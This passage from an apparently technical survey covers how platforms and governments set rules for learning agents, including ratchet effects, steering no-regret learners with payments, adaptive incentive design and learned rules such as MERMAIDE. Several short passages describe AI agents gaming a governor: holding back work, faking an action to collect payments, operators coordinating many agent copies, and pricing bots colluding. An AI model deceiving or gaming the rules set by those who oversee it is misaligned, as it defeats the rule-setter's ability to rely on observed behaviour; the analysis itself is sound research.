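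Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the governor choose at random among several rules. They define a mixture of rules as stable if no single rule would have had a lower average loss on the behaviour that the mixture produced. They prove that a governor can find such a mixture with any no-regret method, meaning one for which the gap between its average loss and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight shrinks to zero. After T rounds, the governor draws at random from the T rules it has used. The proof makes no assumption about how agents respond.

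In the congestion example, posting the average of everything observed so far is such a method. Starting from a forecast of 0, the governor posts 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on. The forecasts approach ½, but each time either all the agents arrive or none do. The result is stable in the sense of the theorem, but it would not satisfy a governor that wanted steady traffic.

The guarantee also assumes that agents respond to the rule the governor draws, not to the lottery. A platform could draw a fee separately for each agent, but a state would find it harder to justify setting people's taxes at random.

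Finding the mixture with standard methods can take a great many changes of rule. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number to roughly

d × log(1/a),

where d is the number of parameters in the rule and a is the accuracy the governor wants. For a tax schedule with seven rates and an accuracy of 0.001, this is about 48, if one ignores constants and smaller factors. The guarantee for ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the rule in small steps, grows with 1/a², or a million. The faster method uses each trial to measure the slope of the loss, discards part of the remaining range of rules, and calculates the weights of the mixture at the end. It requires a convex loss, one with no separate valleys. Farina and Perdomo also proved that for high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case.

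Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that pace, 48 trials would take a year or two. Even then, the governor's mixture would be stable but not necessarily good.

### Improvements that turn into losses

Before each reset, the governor has to judge whether the new rule is better, and it can easily judge too early. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often an apparent improvement becomes a loss once others respond. They studied players changing their strategies in games, but a governor changing a rule has the same problem. In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, 2.5 per cent of apparent improvements had become losses after opponents took one step to adapt, and 51.7 per cent had after eight steps. A short trial would have approved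 nearly all of these changes, just as a short tax year misled the planner in *LLM Economist*.

The researchers also compared choices at 90 decision points in Leduc, an even simpler poker game and Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. At 51 of them, none of the options that looked best beforehand was still among the best after others had responded.

An evaluation can be accurate overall and still lead to such mistakes. Suppose a simulator ranks 100 rules correctly except that it swaps two neighbours. Its overall accuracy is almost perfect, but a governor relying on it to choose between those two rules will always pick the wrong one. Governors that change their rules in small steps face many choices between close neighbours.

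Wang and colleagues propose reserving resource-intensive trials for the options where a result is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight options and four trials, the option chosen this way fell short of the best one by 0.0055 on average, compared with 0.0435 when the options to test were picked at random. The method made almost no difference in the simpler poker game, and the main result in Melting Pot was inconclusive.

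### Agents that see the reset coming

The basic theory assumes that the same rule always produces the same behaviour. This is unlikely if agents know that the governor will use their behaviour to set the next rule. They then respond to the whole resetting procedure, so the governor can no longer learn how they would behave under a rule it intended to keep.

One result of resetting the rule is what economists call the *ratchet effect*: agents hold back because good results bring harder targets. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described basing future targets partly on current performance as an almost universal feature of economic planning. The practice is also common in companies. V. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* mentions firms that adjust sales quotas to past sales, and workplace studies going back to 1931 in which workers restricted their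 output.

Suppose a platform pays an agent a fixed fee, plus 10 for each unit of work above a target and minus 10 for each unit below it. Doing w units costs the agent w²/2. With a fixed target, the agent does 10 units, since the next unit would then cost more than 10. Now suppose that each extra unit raises the next period's target by k, and that the agent values the next period at 0.9 of the present one. An extra unit brings in 10 now and loses the agent 10k later, which is worth 9k today. The agent therefore does

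w = 10 − 9k.

If the platform raises the next target by half of any improvement, the agent does 5.5 units. If it raises the target by the full improvement, the agent does one unit and would appear barely capable of work in the platform's records.

Agents that differ in ability have a further reason to hold back, because a capable agent that reveals its ability will face tougher terms. Laffont and Tirole's *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985) studies a two-period model in which the governor updates its payment scheme after the first period, and shows that no first-period scheme can fully separate agents by ability. Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* allows any number of periods. In its model, if both sides are very patient and productive workers are rare, the firm offers everyone the same contract and never learns who is productive.

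Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. In an experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*) found substantial holding back without labour-market competition and almost none with it. Having many agents can also help keep the governor to its promises. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a governor that broke its promises to agents who had revealed their abilities would learn nothing from later agents, which deters it from doing so.

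A platform with many agents could also base a common target on their average work. If 100 agents belong to separate operators, each has only a hundredth of the influence on the target, so it does 9.91 units instead of one. But AI agents often share an operator. An operator with 40 of the 100 agents considers the effect on all 40 and has each do 6.4 units. If it runs all 100, each does one unit again. The platform would therefore need to know which agents share an operator.

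### Misleading a governor that learns

Agents can gain from misleading the governor even if they have no private information. In Bhaskar's model, neither the governor nor the agent knows how hard a job is, and the governor cannot observe effort. If the agent shirks, the governor sees a poor result, concludes that the job is hard and offers better terms. The governor can deter shirking by paying more for good results. But then the agent may overwork in the first period and quit if the governor decides that the job is easy. Bhaskar shows that the governor cannot induce any moderate level of effort in the first period.

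An agent that manipulates the governor's learning may accept a worse result now to get a better rule later. This differs from ordinary gaming, in which an agent tries to get a better result under the current rule, as when a borrower changes payment habits to improve a credit score.

Methods that learn from few trials are especially vulnerable to manipulation. In the grid example, the operator calculated the stable forecast from demand of 10 on the first day and −5 on the second. Suppose the agents would benefit from a higher forecast and hold back enough power on the second day to make demand 0. The operator would then estimate ε as −1 and set the forecast to 5 instead of 4. One unusual day would matter much less if the operator averaged over many days. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) includes robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems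 for rules that governors learn from data.

### The case for committing

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at every moment than by committing to a rule. In one of their examples, if people believed that the government would never build flood defences on a flood plain, they would not build houses there, and nobody would need the defences. But once the houses are there, building the defences is the government's best choice, and people build houses because they foresee this.

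A platform can face the same difficulty. Suppose an operator must spend 30 to connect its agent, the connection is worth 50 to the operator, and the platform announces a fee of 15. Both would gain. But once the operator has spent the 30, the platform could raise the fee to almost 50 without losing the agent. An operator that expects this won't connect, so the platform earns nothing. The platform will see that nobody connects, but it won't be able to tell from its data that a fee of 15 would have worked if operators had trusted it to keep the fee there.

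Kydland and Prescott also considered a government that repeatedly re-estimates its model of the economy and resets its policy. In some of their examples, the process never settled and made the economy less stable. In most, it settled on a policy worse than the government could have achieved by committing to a policy in advance. In the terms used by Perdomo and colleagues, the policy it settled on was stable but not optimal.

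*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) treats a planner's inability to commit to future targets as the realistic case. A planner that promises not to raise a target will be tempted to break the promise once it sees how much a firm can produce. Publishing the code that updates a rule may make such a promise easier to check, but the governor can usually still replace the code.

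### How often should a governor reset?

A governor that resets its rule often can correct its mistakes, but this gives agents a reason to hold back or mislead it. Committing to a rule removes that reason, but the governor then can't revise the rule if its original forecast was wrong. The Lucas critique is therefore most serious for a committed rule, because the governor must predict how agents will respond before it has seen them respond.

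To see how the two drawbacks change, suppose the platform with work targets now resets the target every n periods to the agent's average work since the last reset. Conditions also drift at random, typically by 1 per period, so after n periods the right target has typically moved by √n.

| Periods between resets | Average work per period | Typical drift before the next reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
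| 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| 52 | 9.7 | 7.2 |

With a reset every 12 periods, the agent does 8.3 units of work in the first period and 4.6 in the last, because work done just before a reset raises a target that will soon take effect. A governor that looked only at the most recent data would see the agent at its least productive.

The best interval between resets depends on how quickly conditions change and how patient the agents are. If agents care only about the current period, the platform can reset the target every time without causing a ratchet effect. But it still has to wait long enough to see the full response to each rule, as the poker results show.

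A governor can also commit to a procedure for changing the rule. It could pass on only part of any improvement, or set each operator's target from the results of other operators. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new rules take effect after two years. A delay makes it harder for a governor to exploit agents that have already committed, but it also gives agents time to act before the new rule takes effect, as US executives did in 1992. Some payment schemes have proofs about how learning agents will respond, which would reduce the need for later corrections.

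For AI agents, the operator's patience is usually what matters. An agent may run for an hour and have no stake in next month's target, but its operator can instruct it to hold back to benefit later agents. A commitment therefore has to last long enough to matter to a firm that plans over years, even though the agents it applies to may change every few months.

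## What can be guaranteed when agents learn in ways the governor does not know?

A governor that commits to a rule for years has to predict how agents will respond to it, often without knowing how they learn. For some rules, it is possible to prove how agents will respond under almost any method of learning. The simplest of these rules make one action best for an agent whatever the others do. Others use payments to lead agents to a chosen outcome, and work for any agent that does not keep making the same mistake. But the proofs assume that agents' aims stay fixed, that the governor knows every action open to them, and that nobody acts to influence the governor's next rule.

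### When one action is always best

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent values the item at 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins and leaves the agent a surplus of 3. If it is 12, the agent would have to pay 12 to win, a loss of 2. A bid of 10 wins in the first case and is outbid in the second, which is the better result both times, and the same reasoning works for every other rival bid.

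Economists call an action *dominant* if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other agents do. A rule is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* if telling the truth is dominant for every agent. Under such a rule, the agent's best bid is still 10 even if its rivals retrain, copy one another or bid at random. If winners paid their own bids instead, the agent would want to bid just above 7, and its best bid would change whenever its rivals learned to bid differently.

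Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* that a seller can experiment with reserve prices without distorting the bids it learns from. Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy even if the reserve, the price below which the seller will not sell, is badly chosen. This is true only of agents that consider one auction at a time, since the ratchet effect gives returning bidders a reason to bid low.

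Dominance protects against agents acting separately, but not against groups. Suppose two agents value an item at 10 and 8, and the next-highest value is 3. With truthful bids the price is 8. If the agent with a value of 8 agrees to bid nothing, the price falls to 3 and the pair can share the 5 they save. Economists call such a group a bidding ring. The agent that agreed to bid nothing has little reason to break the deal, because it would still lose if it bid 8. AI agents may not need a deal, since an operator that runs both can tell one not to bid.

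Auctions for bundles of items have another weakness. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, agents bid on combinations of items, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total bids. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' value, as measured by their bids. With a single item, this is the second-price auction. Truthful bidding is again a dominant strategy for an agent with one account.

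Now suppose there are two items. A rival bids 10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, and an agent values each item at 4. If the agent bids truthfully, the rival wins and pays 8. But the agent can win both items by opening two accounts and having each bid 12 for a different item. If either account were absent, the other's bid of 12 would still beat the rival's 10, so neither account takes anything from the other bidders, and neither pays anything. The agent gets the pair for free, even though it values the pair at 8 and the rival values it at 10.

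Copying agents makes this easy, just as it makes it easy to split income between accounts to avoid tax. A platform that runs such auctions therefore has to verify who is behind each account.

### Agents without regret

Most rules leave agents without a dominant action, so the governor needs some assumption about how they choose. A fairly weak one is that they have little regret. Let aₜ be the agent's action in round t, and let uₜ(a) be what action a would have earned in that round, including any payment from the governor. Regret after T rounds is

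R(T) = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ).

An agent's regret after T rounds, R(T), is the difference between what the best single action would have earned if played every round and what the agent earned. An agent that earned 250 over 100 rounds, when one action would have earned 300, has a regret of 50, or 0.5 per round. A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose learning method makes its average regret, R(T)/T, shrink to zero as T grows. Standard methods keep R(T) to about √T if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so average regret is about 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

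The governor does not need to know which of these methods an agent uses. But low regret does not determine where agents end up, as a game called the stag hunt shows. Two agents each choose what to hunt, and the table gives an agent's payoff.

| | Other agent hunts stag | Other agent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is the better choice only if the other agent hunts stag more than three-quarters of the time. Two agents that start out cautious will both settle on hare. Neither has any regret, because hare was the best response to what the other was doing, yet both would earn more if both switched to stag.

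### Steering by promises

Suppose the governor promises 3.5 to any agent left hunting stag alone. Hunting stag now earns an agent 3.5 if the other agent hunts hare and 4 if the other hunts stag, so it beats hunting hare either way. Both agents learn to hunt stag, and the governor then pays nothing because neither is hunting stag alone.

If hare is really worth 3.6, the promise does not guarantee that agents will end up hunting stag. An agent whose partner hunts hare does better by hunting hare too, so the pair can keep hunting hare forever. The promise still helps agents that are already inclined to cooperate, because stag becomes worthwhile if the partner chooses it more than 20 per cent of the time, instead of 90 per cent without the promise. But the result now depends on where the agents start.

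Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, prove that promises like this work in general. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the target is an equilibrium in which each agent has one definite action. The governor pays an agent

- α if all agents play their target actions,
- 1 + α if the agent plays its target action and somebody else does not,
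- nothing if the agent does not play its target action.

The promise of 1 equals the most that any outcome can be worth, so the governor does not need to estimate the payoff from hunting hare. In the stag hunt, this corresponds to a promise of 4, which is enough whenever hunting hare pays less than 4. The governor must still know that the target is an equilibrium.

The small bonus α breaks ties. Without it, the target action might only equal some alternative, and a no-regret learner could choose either. With it, every departure from the target adds at least α to the agent's regret, so an agent with a regret of √T can depart at most √T/α times. The governor pays α in every round and about 1 more in rounds when somebody departs. Ignoring constants and the number of agents, the average payment is

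α + 1/(α√T).

A smaller bonus costs less per round but allows more departures. The best choice is α = T^(−1/4), which makes the two terms equal. The average payment is then about 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after 100 million, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

The total payment keeps growing, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total is enough. Suppose the agents are in a poor equilibrium. To move them, the governor has to offer a large enough payment in some round that staying there is no longer their best choice. The agents can collect that payment, which is more than ½ in the example used for the proof, and then return to the old equilibrium. A budget of B runs out after at most 2B such payments, so the agents add only a limited amount of regret and still count as no-regret learners. The proof shows that some no-regret learners would defeat the governor,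 but it doesn't show that typical ones would.

Steering can also fail because the governor sees too little. When agents move in turn, a governor may see the moves they made but not what they would have done at points the game never reached. In that case, for any cap on the payment per round, there is a game in which steering is impossible. An example is a stag hunt with n agents. In most rounds, a single agent hunts and earns ½ for hare and nothing for stag. In one round out of n + 1 on average, everyone hunts in turn. The first agent to choose hare ends the hunt, and each agent earns 1 if all choose stag. An agent cannot tell which kind of round it is in.

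If the governor paid for stag in solo hunts, it would have to keep paying after everyone had reached the target. It can avoid this by paying an agent that chose stag in a joint hunt that another agent then ended. But if all the others choose hare, an agent can earn this payment only when it moves first, which happens in one of every n joint hunts, where n is the number of agents. To make up for the solo hunts, the payment has to exceed n/2. With 100 agents, that is more than 50 times the largest payoff in the game. If the governor can let its largest payment grow over time, steering works again, but the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8).

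This limit may matter less for AI agents. If operators let the governor run copies of their agents, it can find out what they would do at any point in the game. Zhang and colleagues show that a governor that sees full strategies can again use capped payments and achieve the faster rate. If the best equilibrium requires agents to randomise, the governor may also have to send them private recommendations, because payments alone cannot always lead agents to that equilibrium.

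### When the governor does not know the payoffs

A governor cannot discover what an agent wants by raising the payment for stag until the agent switches. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A no-regret learner responds to its whole history, so it may switch long after the payment has made switching worthwhile. It may also have earned more so far than any single action would have earned. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the agent is 500 ahead of the best single action, it can do anything for the next 500 rounds without building up regret, and the governor learns nothing from its choices in those rounds.

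The governor keeps lowering the payment for whichever action the agent chooses and raising the payment for the others. The agent shifts toward better-paid actions until all its actions are worth the same to it, and the governor can then infer the agent's own payoffs from the average payments. In the stag hunt, suppose the partner always hunts stag and the governor's payments for the two actions must add up to 8. The payments will average about 3.5 for stag and 4.5 for hare, which makes each action worth 7.5 to the agent. The governor can conclude that, without the payments, stag is worth 1 more than hare.

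To keep the partner hunting stag, the governor sends it a private signal and pays it well for obeying. The governor then repeats this for every other combination of actions. Agents must have low regret for each signal separately, so that what they experienced under one signal does not affect how they act under another.

The governor has to see every agent's action in every round. If there are M combinations of actions, learning the payoffs to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² and to some fixed power of M. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The number of agents is a bigger obstacle, because two agents with two actions each have four combinations, while twenty have more than a million. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method of learning all the payoffs takes a number of rounds that grows at least roughly in proportion to M. They leave open whether a governor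 could steer agents after learning only some of them.

Once the governor has estimated the payoffs, it can steer the agents with payments that include a margin of twice the possible estimation error. The promise of 3.5 would not have failed with such a margin. The governor's average result then approaches the most that any governor, even one that knows the payoffs from the start, can guarantee against no-regret learners. The gap shrinks as T^(−1/4).

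But a governor can learn from an agent's choices only how the agent's payoffs differ between its own actions. Suppose each agent in the stag hunt also loses 5 whenever its partner hunts stag, perhaps because the hunt tramples its crops. It cannot prevent this loss by changing its own action, so it behaves as before. Each agent now gets −1 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. A governor that assumed the original payoffs would steer both agents to stag, leaving each 4 worse off than if both hunted hare. The governor therefore needs evidence other than behaviour to judge the agents' welfare.

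### When agents learn in another way

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, doubt that all agents have low regret, since this usually requires careful use of the whole history. People, for example, tend to give recent experience too much weight. The study considers *Markovian* agents, whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and current rewards:

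πₜ₊₁ ~ f(πₜ, r + uₜ).

Here π is the agents' strategies, r their own rewards, uₜ the governor's payments and f the way the agents learn. The governor knows the game and sees the agents' current strategies. It doesn't know f, but it has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. It can practise on simulations of every candidate, but gets only one attempt with the real agents.

For a common family of methods, in which agents gradually shift towards actions with above-average rewards, Huang and colleagues prove that payments can bring agents as close to a target as the governor wants, given enough time and large enough payments, if every action starts with a nonzero probability. If f is unknown, the governor must first identify it from a list of candidates. If it can always find a payment to which any two candidates respond noticeably differently, the number of tests grows only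 with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The proof covers how close agents get to the target, but does not show that the average payment shrinks to zero.

A stag hunt experiment shows what happens if the governor misjudges how fast agents learn. The agents had an average learning rate of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the governor had 500 steps to steer them. The researchers trained one payment plan for each rate and a third that inferred the rate along the way.

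| Payment plan | Success with slower agents | Cost | Success with faster agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slower agents | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for faster agents | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the rate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A governor that assumed agents learned faster than they did usually failed to reach its target, while the opposite mistake raised the cost by almost half. If the governor cares mainly about reaching the target, it is safer to assume that agents learn slowly.

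The list of candidates can include agents that exploit the governor. In another experiment, ten agents had to cooperate, and some were "avaricious", meaning that they learned more slowly when payments passed a threshold, which prolonged the payments. Each agent had three possible types, so there were 59,049 possible populations. Avaricious agents behave like ordinary ones below the threshold, so small test payments do not expose them. Tests designed to separate the types identified the agents' types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random tests took more than 300. But the governor has no guarantee if the agents use a strategy that is missing from the list.

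### When responses are noisy

In *adaptive incentive design*, the governor estimates agents' preferences from imperfect records while it tries to move them to a target. In the earlier platform example, agents do 10 − t units of work at a fee of t. If the platform doesn't know this formula, it can try several fees and fit a line to the results. If it always charges 5, all its data lie near one point, and lines with very different slopes fit equally well. The platform therefore has to try other fees from time to time, but each trial moves agents away from the target.

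Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, work out how much of this probing is necessary. Their governor tracks how precisely its data determine the agents' preferences. When precision falls behind a schedule, the governor sets incentives at random and updates its estimates. Otherwise it sets the incentive its estimates imply. The governor's regret is the sum of squared distances between the agents' behaviour and the target. For agents that do not affect one another, this regret grows no faster than t^(2/3) log t over t rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

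Later in 2026, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang extended the method to agents that affect one another, in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*. They also reduced the growth of regret to √t log t, now measuring regret by the squared difference in social cost. The number of probing rounds grows at the same rate. Ignoring constants, the governor probes in about 9 per cent of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4 per cent of the first million.

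Random errors are more harmful if they affect the agents' behavior and not just the governor's records. An agent might respond to the fee plus a private cost that varies from day to day. An ordinary fitted line is then biased, however much data the governor collects. Vasileiou and colleagues remove the bias by issuing the same incentive three times and using the separate responses to correct for one another, which preserves the rates. This works if the errors in the three trials are independent. An agent that learned from one trial and acted differently in the next could violate that assumption.

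Both papers assume that agents respond optimally as soon as an incentive changes, but the simulated workers in *LLM Economist* did not. The governor also has to know the general form of the agents' costs. In one test, the true costs involved sines and cosines, and the governor approximated them with polynomials. Its incentive settled near the right value but never reached it. The error would be much larger if the model omitted an option available to the agents, such as packing work into fewer calls.

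*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared environment that agents' actions change, as when several countries' emissions accumulate. Agents plan a whole season at a time, and afterwards the governor sees a noisy record of their actions and the environment. Average regret shrinks to zero, and so does the difference between the taxes the governor collects and the subsidies it pays. If n quantities describe the environment, the bound on average regret after H seasons falls roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)). Reducing the bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as many seasons if n is 1 and ten million times as many if n is 3. Actual regret may be lower than the bound, but a governor could not rely on this proof in a complicated environment.

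### When the governor needs honest reports

Sometimes a governor pays agents for information that it cannot check. Suppose it asks two agents to label images, and looking at an image costs an agent 1. Both labels are equally common, two honest reports match 75 per cent of the time, and a guess matches an honest report 50 per cent of the time. If the governor pays B for a match, looking is worthwhile when

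0.75B − 1 ≥ 0.5B,

so B has to be at least 4. A governor that doesn't know the 75 per cent might pay 3. The agents would then guess, and their reports would give it no information about the right payment.

The *distributionally robust adaptive mechanism* of Han and colleagues avoids this by making honesty worthwhile under every possibility consistent with the data so far. In the example, the governor pays 5 if it knows only that honest reports match 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and about 4.17 once it has narrowed the range to 74 to 76 per cent. Han and colleagues prove that reports stay truthful with high probability, and that the excess payment to N agents over T rounds grows roughly as N√T. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

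Honesty is the best choice only if the other agents are honest, so the guarantee is weaker than dominance. The proof also assumes that agents care only about the current round and that their reports are independent once they have made their observations. Copies of one model could easily violate the independence assumption. If they all make the same guess without looking, they match every time, and a larger payment for matching only makes guessing more profitable.

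### What the proofs assume about agents

Most of these guarantees improve with time, so they depend on agents' preferences staying the same for long enough. By the rough formula for steering, a platform that interacts with agents once an hour would still be paying about 0.39 per round after a month, compared with 0.05 at one interaction a second. Because AI agents can interact quickly, a guarantee can become useful before the operator changes the model. A new model has to learn again, but the governor can keep the same promises if the target is still an equilibrium. A governor that relied on estimated payoffs would have to estimate them again.

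Some AI agents may not learn at all. An agent with fixed weights and no memory of earlier rounds could hunt hare forever, whatever the governor promised. A governor that knows the payoffs can check for this by calculating regret from its records.

The proofs also require a known list of actions, and an agent that writes text and uses software tools has no such list. It might find a way to appear to be hunting stag alone, and the governor would keep paying it indefinitely. A larger promised payment protects better against a mistaken estimate of what hare is worth, but it also makes this kind of deception more profitable.

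Finally, the guarantee holds only if agents do not plan against the governor. The formula for regret takes past payments as given and leaves out how a different action would have changed later ones. An operator may therefore prefer an agent that misleads a learning governor, even if that agent builds up regret.

An operator with many agents can also profit by having one of them depart from its target action. Suppose 100 agents each earn 0.5 from their target action, whatever the others do. Under the general steering rule, if one agent departs, each of the other 99 receives an extra 1. An operator that ran all 100 could have one agent depart in every round, losing at most 0.5 + α and gaining 99 each time. Zhang, Farina and colleagues also describe a rule that compensates agents for what they lose when others depart. It would remove the profit in this example, but the governor has to know the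 agents' payoffs to use it.

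## Do learned rules hold up against agents they were not trained on?

The guarantees for steering depend on assumptions that AI agents may not satisfy, such as low regret and a known list of actions. A governor can instead train a rule on simulated agents and test it on agents left out of training. In studies that have tried this, learned rules usually still help when the new agents resemble the training agents, but they lose much of their benefit when the new agents act more erratically or have different costs. There is very little evidence about agents trained specifically to get around the rule.

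### Steering one unfamiliar learner

In *MERMAIDE*, Banerjee, Phade and colleagues (2023) trained a governor to influence a learner it had not encountered before. The learner repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each with an average reward between 0 and 1 that it has to discover by trying them. The governor's goal is to get the learner to choose one particular action, a*, which is not the one the learner would prefer. The governor can see what the learner does, but not its rewards or how it learns.

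In each round the governor picks a payment of 0, 0.5 or 1, adds it to the agent's reward for a* and subtracts it from the reward for everything else. Over T rounds it tries to maximise

Σ (rₜ − αcₜ),

where rₜ is 1 if the agent chooses a* and 0 otherwise, cₜ is the size of the payment and α is the weight on cost. The tests last 200 rounds, so no score can exceed 200.

The agents use one of two learning methods. An ε-greedy agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that has paid best so far. A UCB agent (for "upper confidence bound") takes the action with the highest value of

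average reward so far + β√(log t / n),

where t is the round and n is how often it has tried that action. The second term is large for actions it has rarely tried, so a UCB agent explores mostly at the start, while an ε-greedy agent never stops.

This affects when payments work. In one demonstration, a governor paid UCB agents either in each of the first 20 rounds or once every ten rounds, at the same total cost. The early payments worked better. But when a* was worth only 0.02 to the agent and its favourite action was worth 0.93, the agent went back to its favourite once the payments stopped.

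MERMAIDE combines a *world model*, here a network that predicts the agent's next action, with *meta-learning*, which trains a strategy to improve quickly after a little experience with a new agent. Training repeats four steps:

1. Update the world model on the agents' past actions and the payments they received.
2. For each of 15 training agents, start from the governor's shared strategy and run 200 rounds. In each round the world model predicts the agent's action, the governor sets a payment, and the agent acts and learns.
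3. Adjust a copy of the strategy to that agent, reset the agent and run another 200 rounds.
4. Change the shared strategy in the direction that would have made the adjusted copies score higher.

The test uses ten new agents with different rewards. The governor gets one practice run with each, updates its strategy, and is scored on a second run after the agent's memory of the first is erased. An operator could reset an AI agent this way or supply a copy, but nobody can do this with a taxpayer.

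Banerjee and colleagues compared MERMAIDE with governors that lacked the world model, the meta-learning or both. They also calculated what a simple rule would score if the governor received the agent's next action in advance. The table gives average scores for governors trained on agents that explored little.

| Test agents | No payments | Neither part | Meta-learning only | World model only | MERMAIDE | Told next action |
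|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, β = 0.17 (as in training) | 3 | 119 | 133 | 123 | 154 | 173 |
| UCB, β = 0.42 | 8 | 98 | 107 | 100 | 129 | 154 |
| UCB, β = 0.67 | 12 | 77 | 77 | 75 | 87 | 126 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 (as in training) | 3 | 115 | 122 | 115 | 138 | 156 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 7 | 54 | 58 | 70 | 85 | 105 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 38 | 37 | 62 |

With ε-greedy agents, MERMAIDE's score drops from 138 to 37. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because an agent that acts at random half the time will choose a* in at most about 110 of 200 rounds, whatever the governor pays. But MERMAIDE's score also falls from 88 per cent to 60 per cent of the score achieved by the governor that knows the next action.

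Comparing governors on the same test agents gives a cleaner measure of how much unfamiliarity lowers their scores. On UCB agents with β = 0.67, MERMAIDE scored 99 after training on such agents and 87 after training on agents with β = 0.17. On agents with β = 0.17, it scored 154 after matching training and 132 after training at β = 0.67. Training on agents with a different β therefore lowered its score by 12 to 14 per cent.

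When Banerjee and colleagues trained the two governors without a world model on agents with ε = 0.5, both learned to stop paying, because payments had so little visible effect on such erratic agents. They then scored between 2 and 11 at every level of exploration, about the same as with no payments. A governor with a world model but no meta-learning, trained on the same erratic agents, scored 102 when tested on the steadiest agents.

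MERMAIDE did worse on agents with a new learning method than on agents with a new level of exploration. When trained on UCB agents and tested without a practice run, it scored 103 on ε-greedy agents with ε = 0.1 and 67 on those with ε = 0.2, compared with 133 and 109 when it was trained on ε-greedy agents. Training carried over better from ε-greedy agents to UCB agents than the reverse, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a governor trained on erratic agents works well on steadier ones.

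The exact scores are not very certain. In a repeat with three more random seeds, the score at β = 0.5 was 108 instead of 129. For ε-greedy agents, the repeat gave 133 at every level of exploration, which must be an error, since an agent with ε = 0.5 cannot choose a* that often.

### Letting sellers adapt before scoring the rule

MERMAIDE's governor deals with a single agent, so its results don't show what happens when agents respond to one another. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) studies a platform with two sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price, given the prices in the last period. Such sellers can learn to keep prices high together without communicating. The platform cannot set prices, but it decides which sellers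 customers see, and customers cannot buy from a seller they don't see.

Each unit costs a seller 1, and the sellers choose among five prices from 0.95 to 2.10. The platform wants to maximise consumer surplus, which is what customers gain from buying minus the price they pay. The study's formula gives a surplus of 0.94 if both sellers charge 1.24, the lowest profitable price, and 0.41 if both charge 1.81. If customers see only one seller, at 1.24, the surplus is 0.77. Showing only the cheapest seller therefore loses some surplus by reducing choice, even when it brings prices down.

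Brero and colleagues used a threshold rule, which shows every seller whose price is at or below some level. They prove that a threshold just above cost brings consumer surplus close to its maximum, since sellers can earn nothing by charging more.

Each trial used to train the threshold has two phases. In the first, the sellers learn from scratch under the rule for 50,000 periods, which don't count towards the platform's score. In the second, the sellers stop learning, and the platform's score is the consumer surplus over the next 30 periods. The platform updates its rule only after the second phase.

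The order matters because a good rule can give poor results at first. Suppose sellers need 40 periods to bring their prices below a strict threshold. Customers see no sellers until then, so the surplus is zero for those 40 periods and 0.94 afterwards. A lax rule that lets both sellers charge 1.81 gives a surplus of 0.41 from the start. The strict rule averages 0.19 over 50 periods, so a platform would choose the lax rule if it scored every period and the strict rule if it scored only the last ten.

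In ten runs, the two-phase method brought consumer surplus close to the maximum and beat the rules earlier researchers wrote by hand. When the platform instead learned alongside the sellers and received a reward in every period, it did no better than the best of those rules. Training also failed if the platform varied its choices at random within a trial, because the sellers could not learn how to respond.

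Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, extend the method to other problems. They prove that the rule that scores best in this kind of training is also the best one to commit to, given the learning procedure that the training assumes. The proof does not cover sellers that learn differently. They also note that a governor may still want to count the adjustment period, for example if people have to live through it.

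### A regulator that only trades

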